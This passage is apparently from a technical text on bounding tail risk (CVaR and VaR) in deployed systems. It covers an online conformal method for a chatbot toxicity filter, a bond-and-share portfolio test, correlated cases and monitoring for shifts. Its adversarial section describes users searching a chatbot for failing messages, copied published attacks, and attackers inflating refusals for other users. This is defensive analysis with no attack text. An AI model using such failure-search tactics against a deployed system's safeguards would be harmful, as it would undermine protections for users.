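Reweighting requires a sample of the new inputs and a stable relation between inputs and losses. The method in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) requires neither. It changes the system's setting λ after each case, using the loss that just occurred.

In their chatbot example, the system shows only responses with a machine toxicity score of at most λ. The method also keeps a threshold c, which plays the role of t in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula for CVaR. With losses and settings scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each step works as follows:

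1. Use the setting λₜ and observe the loss Rₜ.
2. Compute the score sₜ = cₜ + (Rₜ − cₜ)₊/(1−β).
3. Set λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − γ(sₜ − α), where γ is a step size.
4. Set cₜ₊₁ to the value of c between 0 and 1 that minimises the total score over all past losses plus a penalty, √qₜ · (c − ½)².

The penalty prevents large early swings in c. The number qₜ starts at the larger of 1 and (β/(1−β))². It rises by 1 when the loss is at or below cₜ and by (β/(1−β))² when the loss is above it.

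For example, let β = 0.85, α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and c = 0.05. A harmless response with a loss of 0 has a score of 0.05, so λ rises by 0.0025. A toxic response with a loss of 0.65 has a score of 4.05, so λ falls by 0.1975. If c stays the same, it takes 79 harmless responses to undo the effect of one toxic response.

To see why this controls CVaR, add up the third step over T cases:

average score − α = (λ₁ − λ_{T+1})/(γT).

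If λ cannot fall far below zero, the right-hand side is small or negative for large T. The CVaR of the past losses is the lowest average score that any fixed c would have given. The moving threshold's average score can be at most √q_T/(4T) lower, so the CVaR cannot be much higher than that score. The theory keeps λ from falling too far by assuming a safe fallback, such as refusing to answer, that has the lowest possible loss whenever λ is negative.

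The resulting guarantee holds for every sequence of bounded losses, even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing the system's setting:

CVaR of the first T losses ≤ α + C/√T,

where C depends on β, α, γ and the ranges of the losses and settings. For the mean, similar methods have a gap that shrinks like 1/T.

With the settings above and λ₁ = 0.5, the constant is large enough that the paper's theorems give a limit below 1, the largest possible loss, only after about 500 cases, and a limit within 0.1 of the target only after about 25,000. At β = 0.99, the limit is at least 1 for the first 8 million cases. These figures are pessimistic because they allow for a system that has been driven into its fallback. If λ is not negative after 1,000 cases at β = 0.85, the proof implies that the CVaR exceeds the target by at most 0.055.

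Chen and colleagues tested the chatbot version with Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, again using the toxicity scorer Detoxify in place of human raters. They made the responses progressively more toxic in one test and added sudden jumps in another. In both tests, and in another without any change, the CVaR of past losses settled near the target of 0.1. A fixed cutoff from the L-statistic method described earlier, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, kept CVaR well below the target but filtered responses much more strictly than necessary. The tests therefore show that online adjustment can make a system more useful, but they don't show that it prevents failures, because the fixed cutoff didn't fail.

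The second experiment split money each day between US shares and ten-year government bonds from 1991 to 2025, with a target of 0.01 for the 0.85-CVaR. The CVaR over the previous 180 days stayed near the target, rising modestly in crises, while the CVaR of a fixed split rose sharply in 2008 and after the pandemic began. This is better evidence of protection, but the theorem does not strictly apply, because daily market losses have no known maximum and the fallback of holding only bonds can lose money.

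Online control has three drawbacks that a calibration bound avoids. It limits an average over past cases instead of the risk on future ones. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a system that causes 100 maximum losses in 10,000 cases meets the target exactly, even if all 100 fall on the same small group of users. It also needs prompt feedback on losses, which is difficult when a missed tumour comes to light a year later. Finally, it may miss the target early on. Even after Chen and colleagues discarded the first 100 rounds of each test, their chatbot's CVaR started above the target.

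### Users who search for failures

Calibrating on ordinary messages gives little protection against someone looking for a bad answer. If a chatbot fails on one ordinary message in 10,000, a user who tries 1,000 independent messages has a 9.5% chance of finding a failure, and one who learns from each reply may do much better. Once someone publishes a message that causes a failure, others can copy it. If copies make up 2% of traffic and always cause a failure, the 0.99-VaR reaches its maximum possible value, even though the model has not changed.

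Reweighting cannot help if a hostile message that succeeds was never in the calibration population. Hostile messages like those Zollo and colleagues used are useful for testing how the model responds to known attacks, but attackers can change their methods after the developer chooses a prompt.

A developer who can limit the attackers' share of traffic can still use the contamination formula. If limits on new accounts keep that share to 0.5%, bounding the 0.99-VaR requires bounding about the 0.995-quantile of ordinary traffic, which raises the minimum sample from 299 cases to 595. The resulting bound holds for all traffic combined, but it does not limit how much harm the attacks themselves can cause.

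The guarantee for online control holds even when some users are attackers, but attackers can still cause more refusals for other users. In the numerical example, an attacker who causes one toxic response for every 79 harmless ones can do this by stopping the filter from relaxing.

### Repeated and linked cases

Linked cases can invalidate a bound even when the population has not changed. Suppose a developer collects 500 conversations from 50 users, ten from each, and each user's ten losses are identical. The sorted losses then come in blocks of ten. The usual bound on the 0.9-VaR, X(462), falls in the 47th block, so it equals the 47th smallest of 50 independent losses. It is below the true VaR 25% of the time, rather than the 3.9% that would hold if all 500 losses were independent.

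The developer should instead use the second-largest of the 50 user losses as the bound, which fails 3.4% of the time. At δ = 0.05, 50 independent losses can only bound quantiles up to about 0.94, so these 500 conversations cannot bound the 0.99-VaR, and neither could 1,000 conversations from each user.

Real users' conversations are less uniform. Suppose the correlation between two conversations from the same user is 0.3, measured on whether each loss exceeds the VaR. With ten conversations per user, the variance of the share above the VaR rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 conversations estimate that share about as precisely as 135 independent ones would. By a normal approximation, X(462) then falls below the VaR about 19% of the time.

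Choosing one conversation at random from each user restores independence if the users are unrelated. But if some users have many more conversations than others, the bound then describes a random conversation from a randomly chosen user, rather than one drawn at random from all conversations. The developer has to decide which of these the guarantee should cover.

### What monitoring can and cannot detect

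An operator can check whether a VaR bound still holds by scoring a random sample of deployed cases. Suppose at most 1% of cases should exceed the bound, but new cases have raised the share to 2.98%, as in the first example. The operator scores 500 independent cases and raises an alarm if at least ten exceed the bound. This detects the change about 93% of the time, and raises a false alarm about 3% of the time when the share is still 1%. By the time all 500 cases are scored, about 15 of them have exceeded the bound, along with many unscored cases.

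Comparing only the inputs is faster because it requires no scores. It can detect that a hospital is seeing older patients or that a chatbot is receiving messages in a new language. But it cannot show whether losses have risen, and it misses changes that don't alter the inputs, such as a revised treatment guideline that makes old advice wrong.

Neither check can predict a failure whose inputs look ordinary, and the calibration losses contain no information about an attack nobody has invented yet. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to give a useful bound for an arbitrarily different population without data from it. The analyst needs outside knowledge, such as a limit on the share of new cases or on the harm any one case can cause.
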